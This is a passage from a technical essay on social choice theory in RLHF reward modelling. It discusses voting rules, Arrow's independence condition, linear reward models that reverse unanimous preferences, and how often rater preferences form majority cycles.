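If the loss determines the voting rule, developers could start with a rule and design a loss for it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) attempts this for Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise preferences.

The earlier example with 23 voters shows how these rules differ. Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8.

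| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C, B, A | 25, 24 and 20 points |
| Copeland's rule | Three-way tie | Each option wins one majority vote |
| Kemeny's rule | B, C, A | 30 disagreements; the next best ranking has 32 |

The loss for Kemeny's rule, which An and colleagues call Soft Kemeny, is

loss = σ(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / τ)

where τ is a small positive number. If τ is 0.1 and the model scores the chosen response 0.5 higher, the loss is about 0.007. If it scores the chosen response 0.5 lower, the loss is about 0.993. Adding up the losses therefore nearly counts the labels that the model's ranking contradicts. They prove that, as τ approaches zero, the best-fitting rewards give a Kemeny ranking, or the closest to one that the model can represent.

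That best fit may be hard to reach. The ordinary logistic loss keeps growing as a mistake becomes more confident, which pushes the model to correct it. The Soft Kemeny loss levels off at 1, so a confidently wrong model gets almost no push to change. The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, not whether training would find it.

The loss for Copeland's rule is less convincing. It converts the gap between two rewards into a score between −1 and 1, and is lower when the score agrees with the label. A penalty of (λ/2) × gap² keeps the gaps finite. An and colleagues prove that for any single pair, the gap that minimises the loss favours the response most raters prefer. But they point out that the ordinary logistic loss has the same property, and the logistic loss leads to the Borda count when there are three or more responses.

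The proposed loss seems to follow different rules depending on λ. When λ is large, the gaps stay small and the score is almost proportional to the gap. Setting the derivative to zero then makes each reward increase linearly with the Borda count. When λ is very small, the scores can reach their limits, so each label adds a fixed amount to the loss if the model disagrees with it and subtracts the same amount if it agrees. Minimising the loss then means minimising disagreements, which is Kemeny's rule. In the example with 23 voters, a large λ puts C first, a very small λ puts B first, and Copeland's rule gives a tie.

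The experiments do not settle whether the Copeland loss follows Copeland's rule or Kemeny's. With simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, the loss reliably found the Copeland winner when the majority preferences were stable. But if there is a Condorcet winner, both rules rank it first. Converting the labels to majority labels before training is a surer way to get Copeland's rule, although it needs several raters for each pair.

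A loss that uses only the shares p(x, y) cannot implement every voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give points for each position in a ranking, only the Borda count can be determined from these shares. Suppose two raters rank three responses B, A, C and C, A, B. Every pair is split evenly, as it would be if they had ranked them A, B, C and C, B, A. Under plurality, however, A comes last in the first case and ties for first in the second. A developer who wants to use plurality therefore needs to know each rater's first choice, which pooled comparisons do not reveal.

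### Is independence worth having?

The Borda count, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule all violate independence, so a reward model would still violate it if we changed the loss to switch from one of these rules to another. Whether this matters depends on why we want independence.

Arrow's practical reason was that a group should be able to choose among the available options without first finding out what everyone thinks of unavailable ones. He also wanted collective choices to depend on preferences that people could in principle observe, and he thought nobody could observe preferences between unavailable options. Resistance to manipulation, discussed earlier, is another reason.

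The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that this argument confuses two meanings of "irrelevant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with the 2000 US presidential election between George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader. It seems right that the collective ranking of Bush and Gore should not depend on what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But Arrow's condition also excludes what they thought of Nader, who was on the ballot. Preferences about Nader were as easy to observe as any others, and they might have been evidence of how voters saw Bush and Gore.

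Mackie's objection applies well to the colour example. In the first profile, two raters prefer even G to B, while in the second, B is their second choice. It is not unreasonable to treat B better in the second profile, but independence forbids this if it would change the collective order of R and B.

The economist Eric Maskin defends the Borda count along similar lines in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025). He accepts that independence prevents vote-splitting, in which similar candidates divide their supporters and let a less popular one win. But he argues that it is stronger than necessary for this purpose, and that it stops a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. His weaker condition requires the collective order of two options to stay the same across two profiles only if, in both, every rater orders them the same way and ranks the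 same number of options between them.

The Borda count meets this condition because the gap between the points a rater gives two options depends only on their order and the number of options between them. If a rater ranks R above B, R gets one point more than B when nothing is between them and two points more when one option is. In the colour example, two raters have G between R and B in the first profile but not in the second, so Maskin's condition allows the result to change. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition, Arrow's other conditions, the properties in May's theorem and a mild consistency requirement.

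Maskin's argument is a good answer to the claim that a reward model must be defective because it violates independence, but it is a less persuasive defence of how developers train reward models. The number of options a rater places between R and B indicates the strength of the rater's preference only if the list of options is a sensible basis for measuring it. Election candidates are at least serious contenders, whereas the options in RLHF are whatever the language model produced. If the model had written nine versions of G instead of one, each of the two raters who rank G between R and B would give R ten more points than B instead of two, without preferring R any more strongly. Maskin's condition does not prevent this, because it compares profiles over a fixed list of options. A developer who accepts his argument still has reason to remove near-duplicates or use a weighted loss.

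## Can a trained reward model contradict a unanimous preference?

A trained reward model can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. The model calculates all its scores from shared parameters, so raising one response's score usually changes others. If a model could set each response's score independently, it would match every unanimous preference, provided the data were complete.

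### Rewards as weighted sums of features

The simplest case is the *linear reward model*. Each response has a fixed list of numbers, its *features* x₁, …, x_d, and its reward is

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Training can change only the weights w₁, …, w_d, which are the same for every response. Halpern and colleagues describe building such a model by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, using the remaining network's output as the features, and training only the weights. Developers often train the rest of the language model too, so the linear model is a simplification.

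A linear model cannot produce every ranking. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, the middle one can never come first, and only two of the six strict rankings are possible. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, show that a model with d features can put up to d + 1 responses in any order, unless the responses' features line up in a special way. With 768 features, the limit is 769 responses, far fewer than a large training set contains.

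### A unanimous preference reversed

In 2024 Luise Ge and six colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting a linear reward model can reverse a unanimous preference. They assume that each rater also ranks responses by a linear reward, with their own weights, so the model could reproduce any one rater's ranking exactly. They also assume that every rater compares every pair.

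The theorem covers training methods that add up a loss over all comparisons, where the loss depends on the gap between two scores: the rejected response's score minus the chosen one's. The loss must be lower at some gap than at zero. It must also be either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. (A loss is convex if its slope never falls as the gap grows.) The logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model qualifies, as do the exponential and hinge losses, which are also common. For any such loss, there are features and raters for which every rater prefers one response to another but the fitted model ranks it lower.

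A numerical version of their construction has three raters, six responses and two features, detail and friendliness. Raters 1 and 2 give detail a weight of 1 and friendliness a weight of 4. Rater 3 gives detail a weight of −1 and friendliness a weight of 0.

| Response | Detail | Friendliness | Value to raters 1 and 2 | Value to rater 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 7 | −3 | 1.35 |
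| A′ | 2.9 | 1 | 6.9 | −2.9 | 1.31 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| B′ | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.42 |
| C′ | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.38 |

All three raters prefer C′ to C. Raters 1 and 2 like its extra friendliness, and rater 3 likes its lack of detail. But the fitted Bradley–Terry model weights detail at about 0.42 and friendliness at about 0.09, so it ranks C′ below C.

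(The published proof gives the majority raters weights of 1 and 1, under which they would prefer C to C′. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect value and that correcting it saves the theorem.)

### Why the fit goes wrong

We start with only A, B and C. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Since every pair has the same two-to-one split, the best-fitting scores are equally spaced, about 0.47 apart. A has one more unit of detail than B, and B has one more than C, so a weight of 0.47 for detail produces these scores. B is also friendlier than C, but any positive weight for friendliness would make the gap between B and C too large. The best weight for friendliness is therefore zero, although two of the raters care about it more than anything else.

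When the near-copies are added, the model scores C′ below C, because C′ has slightly less detail and the model puts little or no weight on friendliness. The unanimous preference for C′ over C pulls the weights in the right direction, but only weakly, because the two are so similar that moderate weights cannot separate their scores by much. At the fitted weights, this comparison adds 0.71 to the loss for each rater, while a tie would add 0.69. The other 14 pairs are all disputed, and most of them involve much larger differences in features. Ge and colleagues' proof makes the copies closer and closer to the originals, until the unanimous comparison has almost no effect on the weights.

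*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes such contradictions to a limit on the size of the model's weights. If raters agreed on everything, the weights could keep growing until the model separated every pair as far as needed. When raters disagree about a pair, a larger gap between its scores reduces the loss for one side and increases it for the other. Disputed comparisons therefore limit the size of the weights, and the best fit favors the comparisons where weights of that size reduce the loss most.

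They show that an explicit limit on the model's weights can cause the same error with just one rater. Take a rater with weights (0.5, 1) and three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The rater values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the third response beats the second. If the squares of the model's weights must add up to 1, the best fit is about (1.00, 0.06), which scores the third response at −0.09 and ranks it last. This happens because separating the first response from the other two reduces the loss much more than ordering those two correctly.

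The example with three raters uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that four are enough when there are two features. Three are enough only if their features lie on a straight line. Otherwise, the model can give each response any score, as in the unrestricted case.

### How this differs from Arrow's theorem

The reward model puts C′ below C because training fits one set of weights to all the comparisons by minimising a loss. In Arrow's theorem, unanimity conflicts with the other four conditions taken together, but no such conflict forces this error. The weights of raters 1 and 2, or those of rater 3, would put C′ above C.

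The fitted weights make detail about five times as important as friendliness, although two raters consider friendliness four times as important as detail and the third dislikes detail. No average of the raters' weights gives this result. Any average that gives every rater some influence would respect unanimity, even for responses that nobody has rated, because if C′ is worth more than C to each rater, it is also worth more on average.

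So a developer who knew each rater's weights could avoid the problem by averaging them. But estimating the weights takes many comparisons from every rater, and the developer must also decide how to put different raters' weights on a common scale.

Large groups rarely agree completely, but Halpern and colleagues argue that unanimity is still worth studying because it is the strongest signal raters can send and every standard voting rule respects it. Hollender and Kraiczy give a more practical reason. Some developers train models on a short list of written principles, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI. Each principle can be treated as a voter, and two or three principles will often agree. If one response is both more helpful and less toxic than another, a reward model that ranks it lower is plainly wrong.

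### Pairwise majority consistency

The same example also violates *pairwise majority consistency*. If the model can represent a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, this property requires the model to produce that ranking. Raters 1 and 2 are a majority and have identical rankings, so the model should rank C′ above C as they do.

The failure of pairwise majority consistency is less surprising, since the Borda count can overrule a majority even when every response has its own score. It is also less clearly a fault. Suppose a share p of raters have one set of weights and the rest have another. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to switch from following the second group completely to following the first completely as p rises from 49% to 51%. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a gradual compromise may be better in many applications.

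A developer who does want the property can get it by training on majority labels. Ge and colleagues prove that this works for linear models with almost any loss that never decreases, but also that no method using only majority labels can guarantee unanimity in a linear model. Sometimes the majority preferences form a ranking that no set of weights can produce, so the model must reverse at least one of them. The labels don't distinguish narrow majorities from unanimous ones, so any ranking the method produces may reverse a preference that everyone shares.

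This result is closer to Arrow's because it rules out a whole class of methods. It depends on the restriction to linear rewards. With unrestricted scores, training on majority labels gives Copeland's rule, which respects unanimity.

Switching to the Soft Kemeny loss described earlier does not solve the problem either. Ge and colleagues' main theorem does not cover this loss, because it is not convex. But they show that even if training found the representable ranking with the fewest disagreements, that ranking could still reverse a unanimous preference.

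### A Copeland rule for linear models

Ge and colleagues' solution is a rule they call *leximax Copeland subject to PO*, where PO stands for Pareto optimality, another name for unanimity. It works as follows:

1. Count how many head-to-head majority votes each response wins.
2. Consider only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference.
3. Give first place to the response with the most wins among those that can come first in such a ranking.
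4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping the first fixed, and continue down the list.

At least one ranking always passes the test in step 2, because every rater's own ranking does. The rule guarantees unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks a response first if most raters do, and a response in first place stays there if a rater moves it up.

The rule lacks one property that Kemeny's rule keeps in the linear setting. If two groups of raters separately produce the same ranking, combining the groups may produce a different one. It is also slow, because with m responses it can require solving on the order of m² linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. For 2,000 responses, that could mean millions of them.

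Developers can use the rule without complete rankings, but they need to know the majority preference for each pair and which preferences are unanimous. That requires several raters per pair, or estimates of how raters would have voted. The rule also determines only the order of the responses, which is a problem for RLHF because reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between rewards. Many sets of weights can produce the same order with different gaps.

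### Larger reward models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that making the reward model more flexible does not by itself prevent it from contradicting a unanimous preference. They keep the raters' preferences linear but let the reward be a polynomial of fixed degree in the features. For every degree, they construct a case with two features and three raters in which the best-fitting polynomial reverses a unanimous preference. The construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, so 8 responses are enough for a quadratic and 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, provided the size of the parameters is suitably limited.

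Each theorem concerns a fixed model and a dataset constructed to make that model fail. The theorems do not show that a larger model would fail on the same dataset, and a polynomial of high enough degree could give each of the 112 responses its own score. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deep networks and transformers of any fixed size.

Hollender and Kraiczy's own remedy is to change the data. In a linear model, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. In the six-response example, most of the long differences involve much more detail, while the difference for the unanimous preference is short and points in another direction. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the differences cover all directions equally and have equal lengths, the best-fitting weights respect every unanimous preference,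 including preferences about responses outside the data. The result requires at least two raters whose weights point in different directions.

The proof relies on symmetry. With such data, each rater's part of the loss depends only on the overall size of the model's weights and their angle to the rater's own. If the fitted weights contradict a unanimous preference, they can be rotated towards that preference without changing their size. This brings them closer to every rater's weights and lowers every rater's part of the loss, so the original weights cannot have been the best fit.

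Equal coverage of directions is not enough if the lengths vary, and even perfectly balanced data do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that guarantees both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, but the November 2026 version of their paper proves only the unanimity result and suggests reweighting as a topic for future work.

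The developer can easily equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before calculating the loss, but covering all directions is much harder. The responses come from a language model, and nothing makes it vary hundreds of features evenly. Some combinations of features may not correspond to any sensible text. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which unanimous preferences the reward model might contradict than for preventing the contradictions. A unanimous preference is at risk when few comparisons resemble it or when the responses barely differ.

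### What happens with real rankings?

Ge and colleagues and Hollender and Kraiczy prove that violations are possible, but do not measure how often they occur. Nasipuri and colleagues do, using a relaxed version of the linear model. They add a separate correction to each response:

reward = weighted sum of features + correction

Large enough corrections can produce any ranking, so the method finds the corrections with the smallest sum of absolute values that put every unanimous pair in the right order with a gap of at least η. It requires the same of majority preferences, but if these form a cycle, it drops some of them, never a unanimous one. The method needs only a single linear program and, unlike the Copeland-based rule, works even if the raters' rankings do not fit any linear model.

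With m responses, the total correction provably never needs to exceed about η × m²/4, and some cases provably need at least half of that. Choosing a small enough η makes the total as small as one likes, so a small correction does not by itself show that the linear model was nearly right.

The corrections also exist only for responses in the training data, so a developer must score a new response with the weighted sum alone, which is not guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty whenever the weighted sum alone fails to put a pair in the right order with the required gap.

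Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on rankings that Google DeepMind had collected for an experiment on AI-assisted deliberation. For each question, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each run used 500 questions, or 2,000 statements, and represented each statement by 768 features from a fixed text encoder.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
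|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest correction | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Smallest correction plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% |

All three rows describe the weighted sum without corrections. So a Bradley–Terry model trained on real people's rankings did contradict unanimous preferences, though not often. The percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so the model reversed fewer than 20 unanimous preferences in a typical run.

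Some of these reversals may have causes other than the one Ge and colleagues identified. Their theorem assumes that each rater's ranking fits a linear model, but real rankings may not fit one. If no weights could satisfy every unanimous preference, some reversals were unavoidable. The researchers also limited each weight to between −1 and 1 and stopped the Bradley–Terry training after at most 100 steps, either of which could have added errors. The weight limit probably affected Bradley–Terry more than the other methods, because its loss rewards large gaps between scores, while the other methods needed a gap of only 0.00001.

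The new methods' advantage on unanimous preferences is also less consistent than the table suggests. In five of eight further tests with fewer features, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the penalised method did. With 500 features, for example, Bradley–Terry reversed 3.34% and the penalised method 5.07%. The penalised method did better on majority preferences in all eight tests, but it counts a narrow majority as heavily as a unanimous preference, so it may reverse some unanimous preferences in order to match more majority ones.

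The number of features made a larger difference. In runs with 400 statements, Bradley–Terry reversed 14.9% of unanimous preferences with 25 features and 5.7% with 100. This suggests that violations become rarer as reward models get better at distinguishing responses. But the experiment kept the text encoder fixed and tested the models on their training statements. It does not show how often a large reward model contradicts unanimous raters when developers train all its layers, or when it scores responses that nobody has rated.

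## How often do raters' combined preferences form a cycle?

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must accept every profile, but a developer only has to handle the profiles that arise. If raters' majority preferences never formed a cycle, pairwise majority would always give a ranking and would satisfy unanimity and independence. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends partly on how common cycles are.

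### If every ranking were equally likely

The traditional calculation assumes that each rater independently picks a strict ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Social choice theorists call this *impartial culture*. Three options have six strict rankings, so three raters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A only if one rater ranks the options ABC, another BCA and the third CAB. These rankings can be assigned to the three raters in six ways, and the reverse cycle can also occur in six ways. The chance of a cycle is therefore 12 in 216, or about 5.6%.

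The chance rises slowly with the number of raters, to 6.9% for five and about 8.8% for a very large number. If the three majority votes were independent coin tosses, two of the eight possible outcomes would be cycles, or 25%. The real figure is lower because each rater is consistent. Only one ranking in six puts A above B and B above C, whereas independent choices would do so one time in four. The exact limit is

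1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088

The main objection to impartial culture is that it makes every pair of options a tie on average, so the majority for each pair is due to chance. Even slight agreement among raters can make cycles rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 raters rank the options A, B, C and the other 900 choose at random. The expected vote is then 550 to 450 for A over B, for B over C and for A over C, and the chance of a cycle is below one in 1,000.

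The probability of a cycle can also be higher than 8.8%, and a cycle is certain if raters belong to three equal groups with Condorcet's three rankings. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that every way of dividing a large population among the six rankings is equally likely. In its simulation, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. All these figures are baselines for comparison and don't predict what real raters will do.

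### When can rewards agree with every majority?

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, rewards can agree with the majority on every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle rules out such rewards because a ranking by score is always transitive.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. Start with any response and keep moving to one that beats it. Returning to an earlier response would form a cycle, so, because the list is finite, this process must end at a response that nothing beats. That response therefore beats all the others. Give it the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

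Checking responses three at a time is enough to detect any cycle, because any longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If B beats D, then A, B and D form a cycle. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle.

Training may not find suitable rewards even when the theorem shows that they exist. In the first colour profile described earlier, majorities rank the colours B, R, G without a cycle, but the Bradley–Terry fit still puts R first.

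### Many responses, few raters

The paper claims that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. The claim assumes the *Luce model*, which gives each response a positive weight. A rater picks a first-place response at random, with probability proportional to its weight, then picks second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If A has weight 2 and B and C have weight 1 each, the ranking A, B, C has probability 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely, which is the assumption known as impartial culture.

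Let n be the number of responses and m the number of raters, and let every weight lie between a and b. If there are three raters, or at least five, Liu and colleagues prove that

chance of a cycle ≥ 1 − exp(−(a²/6b²)^m × (n − 2)/3)

A similar bound holds for four raters. The chance of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of options (n) grows while the number of raters (m) stays fixed. Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a result about a growing pool of raters, but adding raters weakens the bound.

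With three raters and equal weights, (1/6)³ is 1/216, so the exponent is −(n − 2)/648. It reaches −1 when n is 650, and only then does the bound guarantee a 63% chance of a cycle. For nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's raters ranked for one prompt, it guarantees about 1%. More raters or unequal weights push the requirement much higher:

| Raters | Largest weight ÷ smallest | Responses needed to guarantee 63% |
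|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 650 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,330 |
| 3 | 2 | 41,474 |

The bound is this weak partly because the proof undercounts cycles. It splits the responses into separate groups of three and, for each group, counts only one of the 12 three-rater profiles that produce a cycle. The paper's separate proof for equal weights counts all 12, so each group has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. The chance that no group has one is (17/18)^(n/3), so with 54 responses the chance of a cycle is at least 64%. This second proof still ignores cycles among responses from different groups. Ten responses contain 120 triples, and if three raters rank them at random, an average of 6.7 triples form cycles.

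Random rankings of many responses do produce cycles, as the theorem states, and they do so with far fewer responses than the general bound implies. The weaker part of the argument is its model of raters. Under the Luce model, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with each reward equal to the logarithm of the weight. A reward model can therefore fit the whole population's preferences perfectly, and cycles appear only because a few raters are a noisy sample of that population. For any fixed list of responses with different weights, the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the number of raters grows.

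Liu and colleagues' theorem supports the claim that no reward model can agree with every majority in a small panel of raters over a long list of responses. This is narrower than their conclusion that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. A stronger case would need evidence of disagreements like Condorcet's that would persist even with more raters.

A cycle's position in the ranking also matters. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle, with majorities of 51% to 54%, but a fourth response beats all of them, so a chatbot that only needs the best response could ignore the cycle. Under the Luce model, even a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows (with three raters, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n). The paper uses this result to argue for training methods that mix several responses, but acknowledges that in practice raters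 usually rank only a few.

### The stricter test for a Bradley–Terry fit

Matching every majority is easier than matching the exact share of raters on each side. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, the *log-odds* are log(p/(1 − p)). The Bradley–Terry model sets the log-odds equal to A's reward minus B's, and these differences sum to zero around any loop of responses. If raters compare every pair, an exact fit therefore exists only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of three responses. In Condorcet's example they sum to 3 × log 2, or about 2.08.

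Preferences can fail this test without forming a cycle. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, an exact fit requires 69% to prefer A to C. If only 60% do, the majority ranking is still A, B, C, but no set of rewards can reproduce all three percentages.

Failing the test can also change the learned order, as in the colour example. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes a similar reversal without any real disagreement. After careful thought, every rater in its example would rank A first, B second and C third. But the raters have limited attention, and B's advantage over C is easy to see while A's advantages are hard to spot, so the votes on A are close. If about 60% of raters choose A over B, 60% choose A over C and 88% choose B over C, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. A failed test therefore does not show that raters want different things, because some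 comparisons may simply be harder than others.

Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and found that the log-odds departed from a Bradley–Terry fit in a cyclic pattern too large to be sampling noise. The majority preferences may still not have formed a cycle, because log-odds can fail to sum to zero around a loop of models even when every majority is consistent with a single ranking.

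*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found a more specific misfit in 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores implied, perhaps because voters comparing near-copies concentrate on the few details that differ. Correcting the odds barely changed the order of the models, so the misfit mainly affects predictions of how often one version of a model would beat another.

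### What does an inconsistency cost?

Dong and colleagues measure the damage by comparing a reward model with an ideal predictor that knows the exact share of raters on each side of every pair. They divide the model's extra loss into two parts:

- *Embedding loss* comes from giving different responses the same representation, which hides differences that raters care about.
- *Agreement cost* is the loss that remains because the scores do not match the shares that the model can still see.

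Their example is the familiar cycle with two-thirds majorities, in which the three responses have two yes-or-no features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that sees only the first feature cannot tell the first response from the third, and a model that sees both can distinguish all three. Either way, the best fit predicts an even split for every pair. The extra loss for each comparison of two different responses is:

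| Features the model sees | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The better representation has only moved the loss from one column to the other. As explained earlier, a richer representation never raises the total loss of the best possible fit. Dong and colleagues prove lower limits on the two parts of the loss that move in opposite directions as the representation becomes richer, and argue that an intermediate representation may be best. But opposite movements in the parts do not imply that the total ever rises.

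The size of the majorities matters much more than whether they form a cycle. If each majority in the example were 51% instead of two thirds, the extra loss would be 0.0002, about 280 times smaller, so a cycle among near-ties barely worsens the fit.

Dong and colleagues also tested three real datasets: Jester, in which people rated jokes; Sushi, in which people ranked types of sushi; and MT-Bench, in which people judged chatbot conversations. They represented each item with a pretrained text encoder and varied the number of dimensions. In all three datasets, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as dimensions were added, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

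They present these results as graphs and do not say how many triples formed cycles. That number cannot be worked out from agreement cost, which also includes failures of the stricter test. The intermediate minimum is also puzzling, because the losses come from the same data that the researchers used for fitting. If each larger representation keeps all the distinctions of the smaller ones, fitting a larger one fully could not give a higher loss. One possible explanation is that training stopped before reaching the best fit.

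In their analysis, training can also change how common cycles are. As a policy shifts towards high-reward responses, cycles become more common if they tend to involve high-reward responses, and rarer if they tend to involve low-reward ones. The first case seems plausible late in training, when most responses are competent and the remaining differences are matters of taste.

### Counts from real data

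Direct counts of majority cycles among people rating chatbot responses are hard to find. A count requires at least three responses to the same prompt and several raters for every pair, but many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt or one label per pair. The DeepMind rankings described earlier, in which five people ranked the same four statements, have the right form for such a count.

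The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of options. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) counted the triples whose head-to-head results were not transitive:

| Data | Options | Possible triples | Intransitive triples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes | 100 | 161,700 | 90 | 0.06% |
| Seven elections, combined | 10 to 16 in each | 1,757 | 29 | 1.7% |
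| *Street Fighter* characters | 35 | 6,545 | 476 | 7.3% |

If a large number of people had ranked the jokes at random, there would have been about 14,000 cycles, more than 150 times the 90 observed. Some of those 90 may be sampling noise, since the data average only 67 comparisons per pair. Of the 29 cycles in the elections, 18 come from a single election with 13 candidates, and three elections have none. Cycles are much more common in the video game, where the figures are win rates between characters, not preferences, and one character's strengths can counter another's, as in rock-paper-scissors.

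Tastes in humour differ widely, but most people agree that certain jokes are funnier than others, and this is enough to prevent nearly all cycles. Chatbot responses are probably comparable, because most raters would often agree that some responses to a prompt are better than others. The comparison is weaker when a divisive question has several good responses.

Studies closer to language models don't measure cycles in raters' combined preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had AI judges compare long answers to questions and measured how often each judge's own choices were intransitive. The rate was 4.7% of tests for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Arrow's theorem assumes that each rater is consistent, so we can infer little from these rates about cycles among consistent raters.

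*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The "voters" were measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length, taken three at a time, and the options were models. The search covered 20 combinations of measurements and every triple of models in each subject, which makes it easy to find at least one cycle. The count of subjects also does not measure what share of triples formed a cycle.

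*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built a test set of cycles by switching between criteria. For example, one response might beat another on honesty and lose to a third on helpfulness. The test set shows how cycles could arise if raters cared about different criteria, but not how often cycles arise.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, describes cycles in preference data as likely for near-ties between responses that differ mainly in style, for subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and among groups of raters who disagree, but it gives no rate. Its data preparation corrects contradictory labels or gives them less weight, so a count of cycles in the cleaned data could understate how many the raters produced.

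Taken together, this evidence suggests that cycles with large majorities are rare for most prompts, but it is indirect.

### Preferences that lie along a line

The best-known explanation for the absence of cycles is that raters agree on how the options relate to one another, even if they disagree about which is best. The standard case is single-peaked preferences, where the options can be placed along a line in the same order for all raters, and each rater likes the options less and less moving away from their favourite in either direction. If the options are a short, a medium and a long response, in that order, four of the six strict rankings are single-peaked, and the other two put the medium response last.

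The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences are transitive if raters' preferences are single-peaked along a line, the number of raters is odd, and their rankings have no ties. If the raters are ordered by the position of their favourites on the line, the middle rater and everyone to their left form a majority. All of them prefer the middle rater's favourite, M, to any option on its right. The same argument works for options on the left, so M beats every other option. If M is removed, the remaining preferences are still single-peaked, so repeating the argument gives second place, then third, until the ranking is complete.

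The raters' preferences in Condorcet's example cannot all be single-peaked on the same line. Each of the three options is some rater's last choice, so some rater ranks the middle option last no matter how the options are arranged.

A single exception can create a cycle. Suppose 500 raters rank three responses short, medium, long, another 500 rank them medium, long, short, and one rater, the only one to put medium last, ranks them long, short, medium. Short beats medium by 501 to 500, medium beats long by 1,000 to 1, and long beats short by 501 to 500. Two of these majorities depend on one vote, and a cycle with larger majorities needs many more exceptions. If at least 60% of raters prefer A to B and at least 60% prefer C to A, at least 20% must hold both preferences and so rank B last. In a cycle where every majority is at least 60%, each of the three options is the last choice of at least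 20% of raters, so three responses cannot form such a cycle if almost nobody ranks one of them last.

Discussion may bring groups closer to this pattern. The political theorist Christian List and three colleagues tested this in 2013 with data from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses an issue in small groups and answers the same questions before and after. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on a common line. This share tended to rise after deliberation, especially on less prominent issues and among people who had learned the most. Discussion can thus help people agree on what a question is about even if they still disagree on the answer, a benefit that raters who label responses alone do not get.

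Preferences over chatbot responses are probably single-peaked for some prompts and not for others. If responses differ mainly in length, formality or caution, they can plausibly be arranged along one line that fits every rater's preferences. Even length has exceptions, though, such as a rater who wants either a one-sentence answer or a full tutorial and dislikes anything in between. Responses to an ambiguous prompt may have no natural order. Answers to "Tell me about Mercury" could describe the planet, the metal or the Roman god, and raters could reasonably rank any of the three last.

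Most responses also differ in several ways at once. One may be more accurate, another friendlier and a third shorter, and raters who weigh these qualities differently can rank them in any order. Single-peakedness also becomes a stricter requirement as responses are added. With the responses in a fixed order along a line, 8 of the 24 strict rankings of four responses are single-peaked, but only about one in 1,400 rankings of nine are.

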